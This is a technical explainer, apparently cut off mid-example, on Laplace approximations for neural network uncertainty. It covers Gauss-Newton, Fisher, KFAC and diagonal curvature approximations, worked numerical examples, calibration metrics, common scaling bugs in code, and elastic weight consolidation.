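# Diagonal Fisher and Laplace Approximations in Neural Networks: Overconfidence and When to Trust the Uncertainty Estimates

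## What does a Laplace approximation say about a trained network?

A Laplace approximation adds uncertainty estimates to a trained neural network. Training produces a single setting of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian distribution around that setting, with a width determined by the curvature of the training loss. If the loss climbs steeply as a weight changes, the data constrain that weight and the Gaussian is narrow. The Gaussian is wide where the loss is almost flat, because many values of the weight fit the data about equally well. The uncertainty estimate is the spread of outputs the network produces as its weights vary over this Gaussian.

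The curvature of a network with ten million weights is a matrix of 10¹⁴ entries, too large to store in practice. Practitioners therefore often keep only its diagonal, which treats the weights as independent, or estimate it from squared gradients. Diagonal approximations tend to underestimate variance in directions the data don't constrain and overestimate it on the training data, so these shortcuts only partly deserve their reputation for overconfidence.

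### Softmax probabilities and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier's last step, the softmax function, turns the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ (the logits) into positive numbers that sum to one, $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. People commonly read the largest of these as the network's confidence, but this reading fails on inputs unlike the training data. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The bird's features may match the cat class badly and the dog class worse, and since the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, most of the probability lands on cat. The survey also cites a result that in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero, softmax confidence can keep growing as an input moves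 away from the training set.

Overlap in the final layer may be a bigger problem than extrapolation. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) summarises work by Pearce and colleagues, who give overlap more weight. A network can map a familiar input and an unfamiliar one to nearly the same final-layer features, and no function of those features can then tell the two apart.

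The softmax can represent *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, reasonably well. A smudged digit that might be a 3 or an 8 should get a split probability no matter how many digits the network has trained on. The bird is a case of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited data and would shrink with more. The boundary between the two depends on the model one assumes. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that measuring an extra feature of each input can reduce noise that was thought to be irreducible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats the usual distinction as contradictory.

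For a Laplace approximation, it is enough to define epistemic uncertainty narrowly, as uncertainty about the weights given the architecture. Gawlikowski and colleagues also count a badly chosen network structure and accidents of the training run as model uncertainty, but a Gaussian around one trained solution accounts for neither.

### Weight decay as a prior

Write $\theta$ for the vector of all $D$ weights and $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$. Training on $N$ examples usually minimises a loss of the form

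$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid f_\theta(x_n)) + \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The sum is the cross-entropy loss for a classifier and a scaled squared error for regression with Gaussian noise. The second term is weight decay, which penalises large weights.

Both terms have a probabilistic reading. Suppose that before seeing any data one believes the weights follow a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/\delta$ in every direction. This belief is the *prior*, and its negative logarithm is exactly the weight-decay term plus a constant. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the data and rescales the product. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution over weights after taking the data into account:

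$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)} .$$

The most probable weights under the posterior are those with the lowest loss. Training with weight decay is therefore a search for the *MAP estimate* (maximum a posteriori), written $\theta^*$ below. The number $\delta$ is the *prior precision*, the inverse of the prior variance. The formula above sums the data term over examples, but most training code averages it, so a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0005 on 50,000 examples corresponds to $\delta = 25$.

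### The expansion, with one weight worked through

The constant $Z$ is an integral over all $D$ weights, and for a neural network nobody can compute it. The Laplace approximation avoids the integral by replacing the loss with a parabola. A second-order Taylor expansion around the MAP estimate reads

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

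where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\theta^*$. The first-order term is missing because the gradient is zero at a minimum. Exponentiating the negative of the right-hand side gives the formula of a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$ and precision $H$, so

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\theta^*, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = H^{-1}, \qquad H = \delta I + \sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n ,$$

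where $H_n$ is the Hessian of example $n$'s own term in the loss, also taken at $\theta^*$.

(*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021), the standard modern account, has a minus sign before the inverse and another before the prior term. Both are slips, since its loss is also the negative log posterior.) The same step gives an estimate of the *evidence* $Z$, $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)}(2\pi)^{D/2}(\det\Sigma)^{1/2}$, which is useful for choosing $\delta$.

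Each training example adds curvature to $H$ in the directions that affect its own prediction, and the prior adds $\delta$ in every direction. In a direction where no example adds curvature, the posterior variance stays at its prior value, $1/\delta$.

One example is a network with a single weight, $f(x) = \theta x$, and three training points with inputs 1, 1 and 2 and targets 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6. The noise variance is 0.25 and the prior precision is 1. The loss is then $2\sum_n (y_n - \theta x_n)^2 + \theta^2/2$ and its derivative is $25\theta - 20$, so the MAP estimate is 0.8. The second derivative is 25, with 24 from the data and 1 from the prior. The Laplace posterior is therefore a Gaussian with mean 0.8, variance 1/25 = 0.04 and standard deviation 0.2. Because the loss is a parabola, this Gaussian is the exact posterior.

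The Laplace approximation is not exact for a one-weight classifier. Let the probability of class 1 be $s(\theta x)$, with $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and suppose all four training points have $x = 1$, three with label 1 and one with label 0. With prior precision 1, the loss has its minimum at $\theta^* = 0.505$ and its second derivative there is 1.94, which gives a standard deviation of 0.72. Two standard deviations from the minimum, the parabola has risen by 2.0 on both sides, while the true loss has risen by 1.84 on the right and 2.03 on the left. The true posterior is therefore skewed slightly to the right, which the symmetric Gaussian cannot represent.

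That error is mild, but it can be much worse for deep networks, whose posteriors may have many separate peaks. A Gaussian around one peak leaves out the rest. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) acknowledges that the Gaussian shape comes from truncating the Taylor series and that the result is a pragmatic local estimate around one solution.

### From a spread of weights to a prediction

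To predict the output $y$ for a new input $x$, one averages over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[\, p(y \mid f_\theta(x)) \,\big] .$$

The average is an integral over all the weights, and it has no closed form for a general network either. One option is to draw weight settings from the Gaussian, run the full network with each and average the results (the sampled-network predictive). The other is to replace the network with its first-order expansion around the MAP estimate (the linearised predictive). The two can differ drastically, and only the second leads to a formula.

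Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per output. The linearised network is

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta^*}(x) + J(x)(\theta - \theta^*).$$

A linear function of a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, so the output has mean $f_{\theta^*}(x)$ and covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$. In regression, the observed target also carries noise of variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the weights, and independent variances add:

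$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\; J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top + \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The first variance term is the epistemic part and the second is the aleatoric part. In the one-weight regression, the Jacobian is $x$. At $x = 1$, near the data, the variance is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. At $x = 5$ it is 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.25, mostly from uncertainty about the weight. If every training point appeared ten times, the precision would rise to 241 and the epistemic part at $x = 5$ would fall to 25/241, about 0.10, while the noise variance would stay at 0.25.

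Classification needs one more approximation, because the sigmoid or softmax spoils the integral. For two classes the usual choice is the probit approximation: if the logit has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the averaged probability is close to $s\big(m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\big)$. The four-point classifier shows what the division does. At $x = 10$, far from any training input, the MAP network has a logit of 5.05 and assigns 99.4 per cent to class 1, on the strength of four examples of which one disagreed. The Laplace variance of that logit is about 52, and the averaged probability drops to 75 per cent. Moving $x$ out further drives the MAP probability towards 100 per cent, whereas the Laplace probability levels off at about 75. (The match with the three-in-four ratio of labels is an accident of the chosen prior.)

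In these formulas, if $\Sigma$ is wrong by a constant factor, the epistemic variance of every prediction is wrong by the same factor. If the pattern of its entries is wrong, some inputs get too much variance and others too little.

### Calibration and ranking

The philosophical case for Bayesian inference gives little help in judging such estimates. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that the classical arguments for Bayesian reasoning as the only rational kind apply just to exact inference, and that by their standard everything else is equally irrational. Farquhar instead proposes judging an approximate posterior by measuring how useful it is on particular tasks.

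Predictions are *overconfident* when their stated confidence is higher than the fraction that are correct, and *underconfident* when it is lower. A classifier that gives 90 per cent confidence to each of a hundred inputs is overconfident on that group if it gets 80 right and underconfident if it gets 97 right. *Underfitting* here means that the Bayesian predictions fit the training data worse than the MAP network does. It happens when the Gaussian gives substantial probability to weight settings where the true loss is high. Averaging over these settings makes the MAP network's correct predictions less certain, so underfitting usually causes underconfidence on inputs similar to the training data, and in bad cases it also lowers accuracy.

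The literature relies on a handful of scores.

*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. The value of $-\log p$ is 0.11 when $p$ is 90 per cent, 0.69 when it is 50 per cent and 4.6 when it is 1 per cent, so NLL penalizes confident errors heavily. NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, and a change in NLL alone is not enough to tell which of them changed.

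*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures only calibration. It is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its size. The two groups of a hundred above have ECEs of 0.10 and 0.07. Because the gaps are absolute, a poor ECE can come from either overconfidence or underconfidence, and telling which requires looking at the bins.

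*OOD-AUROC* measures how well an uncertainty score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones ("out of distribution", or OOD). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size. Suppose a regression model gives three familiar inputs standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three unfamiliar ones 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Eight of the nine familiar–unfamiliar pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. Multiplying all six standard deviations by ten would not change it.

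Multiplying every standard deviation by ten changes coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, but leaves AUROC unchanged. If the original standard deviations were ten times too small, intervals meant to catch 95 per cent of outcomes would catch about 16 per cent before the multiplication and 95 per cent after it. If the original standard deviations were right, the multiplication would make the intervals ten times too wide, and they would catch nearly 100 per cent.

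Real networks show the same split between the scale of confidence and the ordering of inputs. Daxberger and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then tested them on images from other sources. The MAP network's average confidence on those images was 76.1 per cent. A Laplace approximation over the final layer, in the variant they found most robust to shifted data, lowered it to 55.7 per cent. The ordering of the inputs hardly changed, with the AUROC going from 92.1 to 92.4.

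### From 1990 to the present

Laplace's method for integrals dates from the eighteenth century. Its use on neural networks began around 1990 with Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where a network for reading handwritten digits needed trustworthy probabilities, and they wanted each output to come with an error bar. They expanded the loss to second order, obtained a Gaussian over the weights and derived the variance of output $j$ as

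$$\sigma_j^2 = \sum_i \frac{\gamma_{j,i}^2}{\beta\, h_{ii}},$$

where $\gamma_{j,i}$ is the derivative of the output with respect to weight $i$, $h_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss for that weight, and $\beta$ is an overall scale for confidence in the training data. This is $J\Sigma J^\top$ with a diagonal covariance, so the diagonal shortcut is as old as the method's use on networks. So is the difficulty with scale. Denker and LeCun conceded in a footnote that $\beta$ was "not as easily measurable as we would like".

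MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, set the idea in a wider framework that offered error bars on weights and outputs and a principled way to choose the amount of weight decay and compare architectures, using the evidence $Z$. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, treated the framework more fully and found that the evidence tracked generalisation well when the model suited the problem. He also argued that the Bayesian approach helps to expose poor assumptions in a model.

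As networks grew, the Hessian became the obstacle to using Laplace approximations. Interest revived after optimisation research produced curvature approximations that were practical to compute. In 2018 Ritter and colleagues used one of these, Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC), to build Laplace approximations for deep networks. KFAC keeps correlations between weights in the same layer by approximating that layer's curvature as a Kronecker product of two small matrices. Daxberger and colleagues then packaged the main variants in a software library, which by default treats only the last layer as uncertain and uses KFAC for its curvature. In their timings, this default took almost no longer than the MAP network, while ensembles of separately trained networks, variational inference and a Monte Carlo sampler took two to five times as long.

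Most current uses follow that pattern and do not change how the network is trained. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) adds a posterior to classifiers that already monitor electricity supply, where retraining is undesirable. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Yang and colleagues apply a similar method to large pretrained models. They freeze the pretrained model, fine-tune a small set of added low-rank matrices (LoRA adapters), and fit a KFAC Laplace approximation to the adapters only.

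The first-order term in the Taylor expansion vanishes only if the weights minimise a loss whose weight decay matches the assumed prior, and a downloaded network may not meet this condition. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* still uses the pretrained weights as the MAP estimate, and describes this as a common approximation. The resulting Gaussian may therefore be centred on a point that is not a peak of the posterior.

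## How is the covariance built, from the full Hessian down to a diagonal?

The Hessian of a network with ten million weights would take up 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry, so practical methods replace it with something smaller. They first drop the network's own second derivatives, then the interactions between layers. Within each layer they either factor the remaining matrix into two small ones or keep only its diagonal. Any of these approximations can be combined with treating only some of the weights as uncertain.

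### From the Hessian to the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix

The loss on example $n$ depends on the weights only through the network's $K$ outputs. Applying the chain rule twice splits its Hessian into two parts:

$$H_n = J(x_n)^\top \Lambda_n\, J(x_n) \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{n,k}\, \nabla_\theta^2 f_k(x_n).$$

$\Lambda_n$ is the $K \times K$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The residual $r_{n,k}$ is the first derivative with respect to output $k$. For a softmax classifier it is the predicted probability of class $k$, minus one if $k$ is the observed label. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) keeps the first part and discards the second:

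$$G = \sum_{n=1}^{N} J(x_n)^\top \Lambda_n\, J(x_n).$$

The discarded part of the Hessian contains the second derivatives of every output with respect to every pair of weights. It takes a lot of computation, and it can make the curvature negative in some directions, whereas a Gaussian's precision must be positive in every direction. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so $G$ is never negative in any direction and $G + \delta I$ always has an inverse.

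Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the error of this step. If every output's second-derivative matrix has norm at most $\beta$, the norm of the discarded part is at most $\beta$ times the sum of the absolute residuals. (Their printed version squares the norm by mistake.) The error is therefore zero when the network fits its training data perfectly.

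A network with two weights in sequence, $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, shows both the error and its size. Take one training example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, noise variance 1 and prior precision 0.75. The loss has a minimum at $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, where the residual is −0.75. The data parts of the two matrices are

$$H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

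With the prior added, the Hessian gives a variance of 2.0 in the direction where both weights rise together and 0.67 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The GGN gives 0.8 and 1.33. The two differ this much only because heavy weight decay keeps the network from fitting its one example. At a prior precision of 0.01, the residual shrinks to −0.01, and the off-diagonal entries become 0.98 for the Hessian and 0.99 for the GGN.

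The two matrices have the same diagonal entries at either setting, because the output is linear in each weight when the other stays fixed. The same holds for whole layers of a fully connected or convolutional ReLU network. With the other layers fixed, the output is piecewise linear in one layer's weights, so the Hessian and the GGN have the same block for that layer, except at the kinks. Dropping the interactions between layers therefore gives the same result from either matrix. Smooth activations and attention layers don't have this property.

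### The Fisher is usually the same matrix

The Fisher is the expected outer product of log-likelihood gradients, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions:

$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p(y \mid f_{\theta^*}(x_n))}\Big[ \nabla_\theta \log p(\hat y \mid x_n)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(\hat y \mid x_n)^\top \Big].$$

The Fisher contains only first derivatives, yet for the common losses it equals the GGN. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is $J^\top$ times its gradient with respect to the outputs, so each example contributes a matrix of the form $J^\top(\cdot)J$, as in $G$. For a softmax classifier with probability vector $p$, the gradient with respect to the logits is the one-hot vector of a label drawn from $p$, minus $p$. Its expected outer product is the covariance of that one-hot vector, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which is also $\Lambda_n$,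 the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. For squared error with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected outer product and the Hessian are both $I/\sigma^2$.

The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal here because $\Lambda_n$ doesn't depend on the label. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) states more generally that they are equal when $\Lambda_n$ has the same average under the model's labels as under the observed ones. A regression network that outputs both a mean and a log-variance breaks this condition because its loss curvature depends on the target. For ordinary regression and classification, the two matrices are the same, so gradients can be used to compute curvature. Replacing the labels drawn from the model with the training labels gives the empirical Fisher, which isn't guaranteed to equal the Gauss-Newton matrix.

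### Layer blocks and Kronecker factors

Grouping the weights by layer divides the GGN into blocks, one for each pair of layers. Most methods keep only the diagonal blocks, which makes weights in different layers independent in the posterior. The posterior then cannot represent trade-offs between layers, such as the one in the two-weight network, where raising one weight while lowering the other leaves the output unchanged to first order.

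The assumption that the covariance is block-diagonal across layers has some support. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) examined the Fisher of small networks and its inverse, which a Laplace approximation uses as its covariance. They found that the inverse is approximately block-diagonal or block-tridiagonal, concentrated within layers and between neighbouring layers, but the Fisher itself is not.

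A single layer's block can still be enormous, and KFAC compresses it. Suppose the layer computes $z = Wa$ from its input $a$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to $z$. Backpropagation gives the gradient for the weight matrix as $g a^\top$, so the Fisher entry for the weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ is a sum over examples of $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l\, g_i g_k]$. KFAC averages the inputs and the gradients separately:

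$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes B, \qquad A = \sum_{n} a_n a_n^\top, \qquad B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \mathbb{E}\big[g_n g_n^\top\big].$$

The Kronecker product $A \otimes B$ is the large matrix formed by multiplying all of $B$ by each entry of $A$. Its inverse is $A^{-1} \otimes B^{-1}$, so we can invert $A$ and $B$ separately without writing out the large matrix.

This step ignores how the size of a layer's inputs varies with the size of its gradients across examples. Suppose a single weight has two examples, one with $a^2 = 1$ and $g^2 = 0.09$, the other with $a^2 = 9$ and $g^2 = 0.01$. The true curvature is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. KFAC multiplies the sum of $a^2$ by the mean of $g^2$, which gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, nearly three times too much, because the example with the large input had the small gradient. Martens and Grosse called the step "a major approximation" and doubted that any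 realistic assumptions would make it exact, though it reproduced the coarse structure of the Fisher in a small digit classifier. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, identify two cases where it is exact, both useful for testing code: a data set of one example, and a network without nonlinearities trained on squared error.

### Keeping only the diagonal

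The diagonal approximation sets every off-diagonal entry of the precision matrix to zero, which discards all information about how weights compensate for one another. It is cruder than KFAC but isn't a simplification of KFAC's output. It keeps the exact diagonal entries of the Fisher, whereas KFAC's diagonal entries are approximate, as the two-example calculation shows.

In the two-weight network, the diagonal precision is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for each weight, so the variance is 1.0 in every direction. The GGN gave a variance of 0.8 in the direction that changes the prediction and 1.33 in the direction that doesn't. The diagonal overstates the variance where the data constrain the weights and understates it where they don't.

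Each example in a ten-class problem adds curvature in at most nine directions, because adding a constant to all ten logits changes nothing. With 50,000 examples, the exact GGN has curvature in at most 450,000 directions, so a layer with a million weights has at least 550,000 directions in which the posterior variance stays at its prior value. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) uses this split to build a posterior with variance only in the directions that leave the network's function unchanged. Kronecker-factored and diagonal approximations can add curvature in directions where the exact GGN has none. A Kronecker product of two full-rank 1,000 × 1,000 matrices has curvature in all million directions, as does a diagonal matrix with no zeros.

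### What each version costs

The computational requirements below are for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. The inversion figures are based on the rule that inverting an $n \times n$ matrix takes on the order of $n^3$ operations.

| Approximation for the layer | Numbers to store | Memory at 4 bytes each | Operations to invert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian or GGN block | 10¹² | 4 TB | 10¹⁸ |
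| KFAC | 2 × 10⁶ | 8 MB | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Diagonal | 10⁶ | 4 MB | 10⁶ |
| Full matrix over 10,000 chosen weights | 10⁸ | 400 MB | 10¹² |

Ten such layers have 10⁷ weights. Inverting their full matrix would take about 10²¹ operations, or roughly four months at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Keeping only the layer blocks cuts this to 10¹⁹ operations, but storing the blocks would still take 40 terabytes.

For a square layer, KFAC needs only twice the storage of the diagonal, so memory is a weak reason to prefer the diagonal. The gap widens when the numbers of inputs and outputs differ greatly. An output layer with 1,000 inputs and 50,000 outputs has 5 × 10⁷ diagonal entries, while KFAC's output factor alone has 2.5 × 10⁹.

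Computing the exact GGN takes one backward pass per output for every example, so 1,000 classes and 50,000 examples require 50 million passes. Drawing one label per example reduces that to 50,000. Dangel and colleagues describe one draw as the usual practice in their KFAC tutorial.

### Treating only some weights as uncertain

The method in the last row of the table fixes most weights at their MAP values and keeps a full covariance over the rest, instead of simplifying the matrix.

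Last-layer Laplace keeps all weights fixed except those in the final linear layer, so the earlier layers act as a fixed function that turns an input into features. Since the outputs are linear in the remaining weights, the GGN equals the Hessian and the linearised predictive is exact. With 1,000 features and ten classes there are 10,000 uncertain weights, so computing a full covariance matrix is feasible.

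A subnetwork Laplace approximation spreads its uncertain weights through the network. Daxberger and colleagues select the weights with the largest posterior variances, a rule that minimises a distance between the subnetwork posterior and the full one if the weights are assumed independent. Computing those variances exactly would require inverting the full matrix, so in practice researchers estimate them with a method that needs less computation, such as a diagonal Laplace approximation. Errors in the diagonal approximation can therefore affect which weights are selected, even though the subnetwork's final covariance is full.

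If the curvature matrix and prior precision stay the same, fixing weights cannot raise the variance of the linearised prediction. For a single output with Jacobian row $j$ and precision matrix $P$, the variance $j P^{-1} j^\top$ is the maximum of $2jv - v^\top P v$ over all vectors $v$. Fixing a weight forces the matching entry of $v$ to zero, which can't raise the maximum. Last-layer Laplace therefore never gives a higher variance than the full GGN, but the diagonal can give a higher or lower one. In the two-weight network, the variance of the prediction on the training example is 0.40 under the full GGN, 0.25 if only the last weight is uncertain, and 0.50 under the diagonal.

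### The diagonal Fisher, step by step

The diagonal of the Fisher needs nothing beyond ordinary backpropagation:

1. Start with a vector $s$ of $D$ zeros, one for each weight.
2. Run the trained network on a training input $x_n$ to get its predicted probabilities.
3. Draw a label $\hat y$ from those probabilities, ignoring the label in the data set. (In regression, draw a target from a Gaussian around the network's output, with the assumed noise variance.)
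4. Backpropagate $\log p(\hat y \mid x_n)$ to get its gradient with respect to every weight.
5. Square each entry of the gradient and add the result to $s$.
6. After repeating steps 2 to 5 for every training example, add the prior precision $\delta$ to each entry of $s$.
7. Take reciprocals. The variance of weight $i$ is $1/s_i$.

The four-point classifier with one weight and $\theta^* = 0.505$ provides a check. The model gives class 1 a probability of 0.624 on each point, and the gradient is the label minus that probability. The squared gradient is 0.142 when the label drawn from the model is 1 and 0.389 when it is 0. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.235. Summing over the four points and adding the prior precision of 1 gives 4 × 0.235 + 1 = 1.94, the same precision that the second derivative gave. Drawing one label per point gives a precision between 1.57 and 2.56, but never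 exactly 1.94. This noise averages out over a large data set.

### Errors that change the scale

The variance comes out too large if the code averages in step 5 where it should sum. Suppose a weight has a squared gradient of 0.0001 on each of 50,000 examples and the prior precision is 1. The sum is 5, so the precision is 6 and the variance is 0.17. The average is 0.0001, so the precision is 1.0001 and the variance is about 1.0, almost exactly the prior's. If the code also averages the prior, by using the weight-decay coefficient of 0.00002 that goes with an averaged loss, the precision is 0.00012 and the variance is about 8,300. Summing over a random subset of 500 examples without multiplying by 100 gives a milder version of the same error.

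The mistake is easy to make because loss functions in deep-learning libraries average by default. Their constants may also not match the likelihood. Dangel and colleagues point out that PyTorch's squared-error loss omits the noise variance and the factor of one half in the Gaussian log-likelihood. In the one-weight regression with noise variance 0.25, the correct precision is 25 and the correct variance is 0.04. Second derivatives of PyTorch's summed loss give 12 for the data part instead of 24, so the variance becomes 1/13, or 0.077. Squared gradients of the same loss give only 6, because squaring a gradient also squares the constant, and the variance becomes 0.14.

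Another error is to square the gradient after it has been aggregated over a mini-batch, which is how PyTorch normally returns it. Gradients from different examples largely cancel when aggregated. Two examples with gradients of 0.01 and −0.01 have a mean gradient of zero, though each constrains the weight. With labels drawn from the model, the expected gradient of each example is zero, so the expected square of the mean over $b$ examples is smaller than the average squared gradient by a factor of $b$. Adding up one squared mean per batch then gives a total too small by a factor of $b^2$. With batches of 100 in the example above, the total comes to 0.0005 instead of 5. Squaring the batch's summed gradient instead gives the right total on average, but with more noise. This fix requires labels drawn from the model, because with observed labels the cross terms need not cancel.

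In KFAC, one factor should be a sum over the data and the other an average. If both are averages, the data term is too small by a factor of $N$, and if both are sums, it is too large by the same factor, which makes the posterior much too narrow. The prior cannot be added directly to the factors because $A \otimes B + \delta I$ is not a Kronecker product. A common workaround, which Daxberger and colleagues describe as potentially crude, adds $\sqrt{\delta}$ to the diagonal of each factor. This introduces an extra term, $\sqrt{\delta}(A \otimes I + I \otimes B)$, which is never negative, so the workaround can only overstate the precision. In a direction where $A$ has eigenvalue 100 and $B$ has eigenvalue 0.01, with prior precision 1, the correct precision is 2 and the workaround gives about 102. Eigendecomposing the two factors makes it possible to add the prior exactly.

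Running the code on a data set with every example duplicated can catch several of these errors. The data part of every precision should double, but it won't change if the code averages over examples.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known use of diagonal Fishers is in continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to prevent this. After task A, the method treats a diagonal Laplace posterior as the prior for task B. Training on task B then minimises

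$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2,$$

so each weight is on a spring whose stiffness is its Fisher entry. The running time is linear in the number of weights and examples. Diagonal Fishers remain in use in this field. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) sets out the method with $F_i$ as an average over the data, and *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) averages squared gradients over a random batch of fixed size.

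Averaging the Fisher over examples instead of summing it does less harm in elastic weight consolidation than in a Laplace posterior for prediction, because $\lambda$ can correct the scale. If task B's loss is a sum and $F_i$ is an average over $N$ examples, the Bayesian value of $\lambda$ is $N$. In practice researchers choose $\lambda$ by search, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did for their Atari games, so a Fisher that is wrong by a constant factor can go unnoticed.

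van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the diagonal. They were the exact expectation over classes, the exact expectation on 500 examples only, one drawn label per example, the observed labels, and squared mini-batch gradients. Two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use mini-batch gradients, which probably makes that version the most common in the field's published results. On a sequence of five digit-recognition tasks, all five reached about 99 per cent accuracy once $\lambda$ was tuned, against 85 per cent without EWC. The mini-batch version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. That fits a squared batch mean. The formula van de Ven prints has a sum inside the square, which would push $\lambda$ the other way.

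On the harder CIFAR-10 sequence, the exact Fisher reached 84.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.6 when computed on only 500 examples, 83.8 with drawn labels, 83.4 with mini-batches and 83.3 with observed labels. The standard errors over 30 runs are about 0.7 points each, so the evidence for exact computation is weaker than Van de Ven's word "significant" suggests. The advice to save time by using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula is still sensible, since the 500-example version took 668 seconds to train, against 817 for one drawn label on every example.

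Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested whether the diagonal identifies the right weights by training a network to play a single Atari game, adding random noise to its weights and recording the score. Noise shaped by the inverse of the diagonal Fisher did less damage than noise spread evenly over all weights, so the diagonal does contain information about which weights matter. But noise confined to weights that were irrelevant according to the Fisher, which should have had no effect, did as much damage as the noise shaped by the inverse. Squared gradients measure the slope only at the trained weights, and a weight with no slope there can still matter when it changes by a larger amount. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that their method probably underestimates parameter uncertainty. For a Laplace posterior, however, the result implies overestimation, because those weights had too little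 precision and therefore too much variance.

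## Is a diagonal approximation too confident or too cautious?

A diagonal approximation can be too confident or too cautious, depending on the input. In the two-weight network above, it gave too much variance in the direction the data constrain and too little in the direction they don't constrain. Both errors come from discarding the off-diagonal entries of the precision matrix, and they can be much larger than in that example.

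### An example with two weights

Take a linear regression with two inputs and one weight for each, $f(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, with noise variance 1 and prior precision 1. There are 101 training examples. In 99 of them both inputs equal 1, in one example the inputs are (1, 0), and in one they are (0, 1). Each example adds $xx^\top$ to the data curvature $G$, so the curvature, the precision $P = G + \delta I$ and the covariance $\Sigma = P^{-1}$ are

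$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 99 \\ 99 & 100 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 99 \\ 99 & 101 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2525 & -0.2475 \\ -0.2475 & 0.2525 \end{pmatrix}.$$

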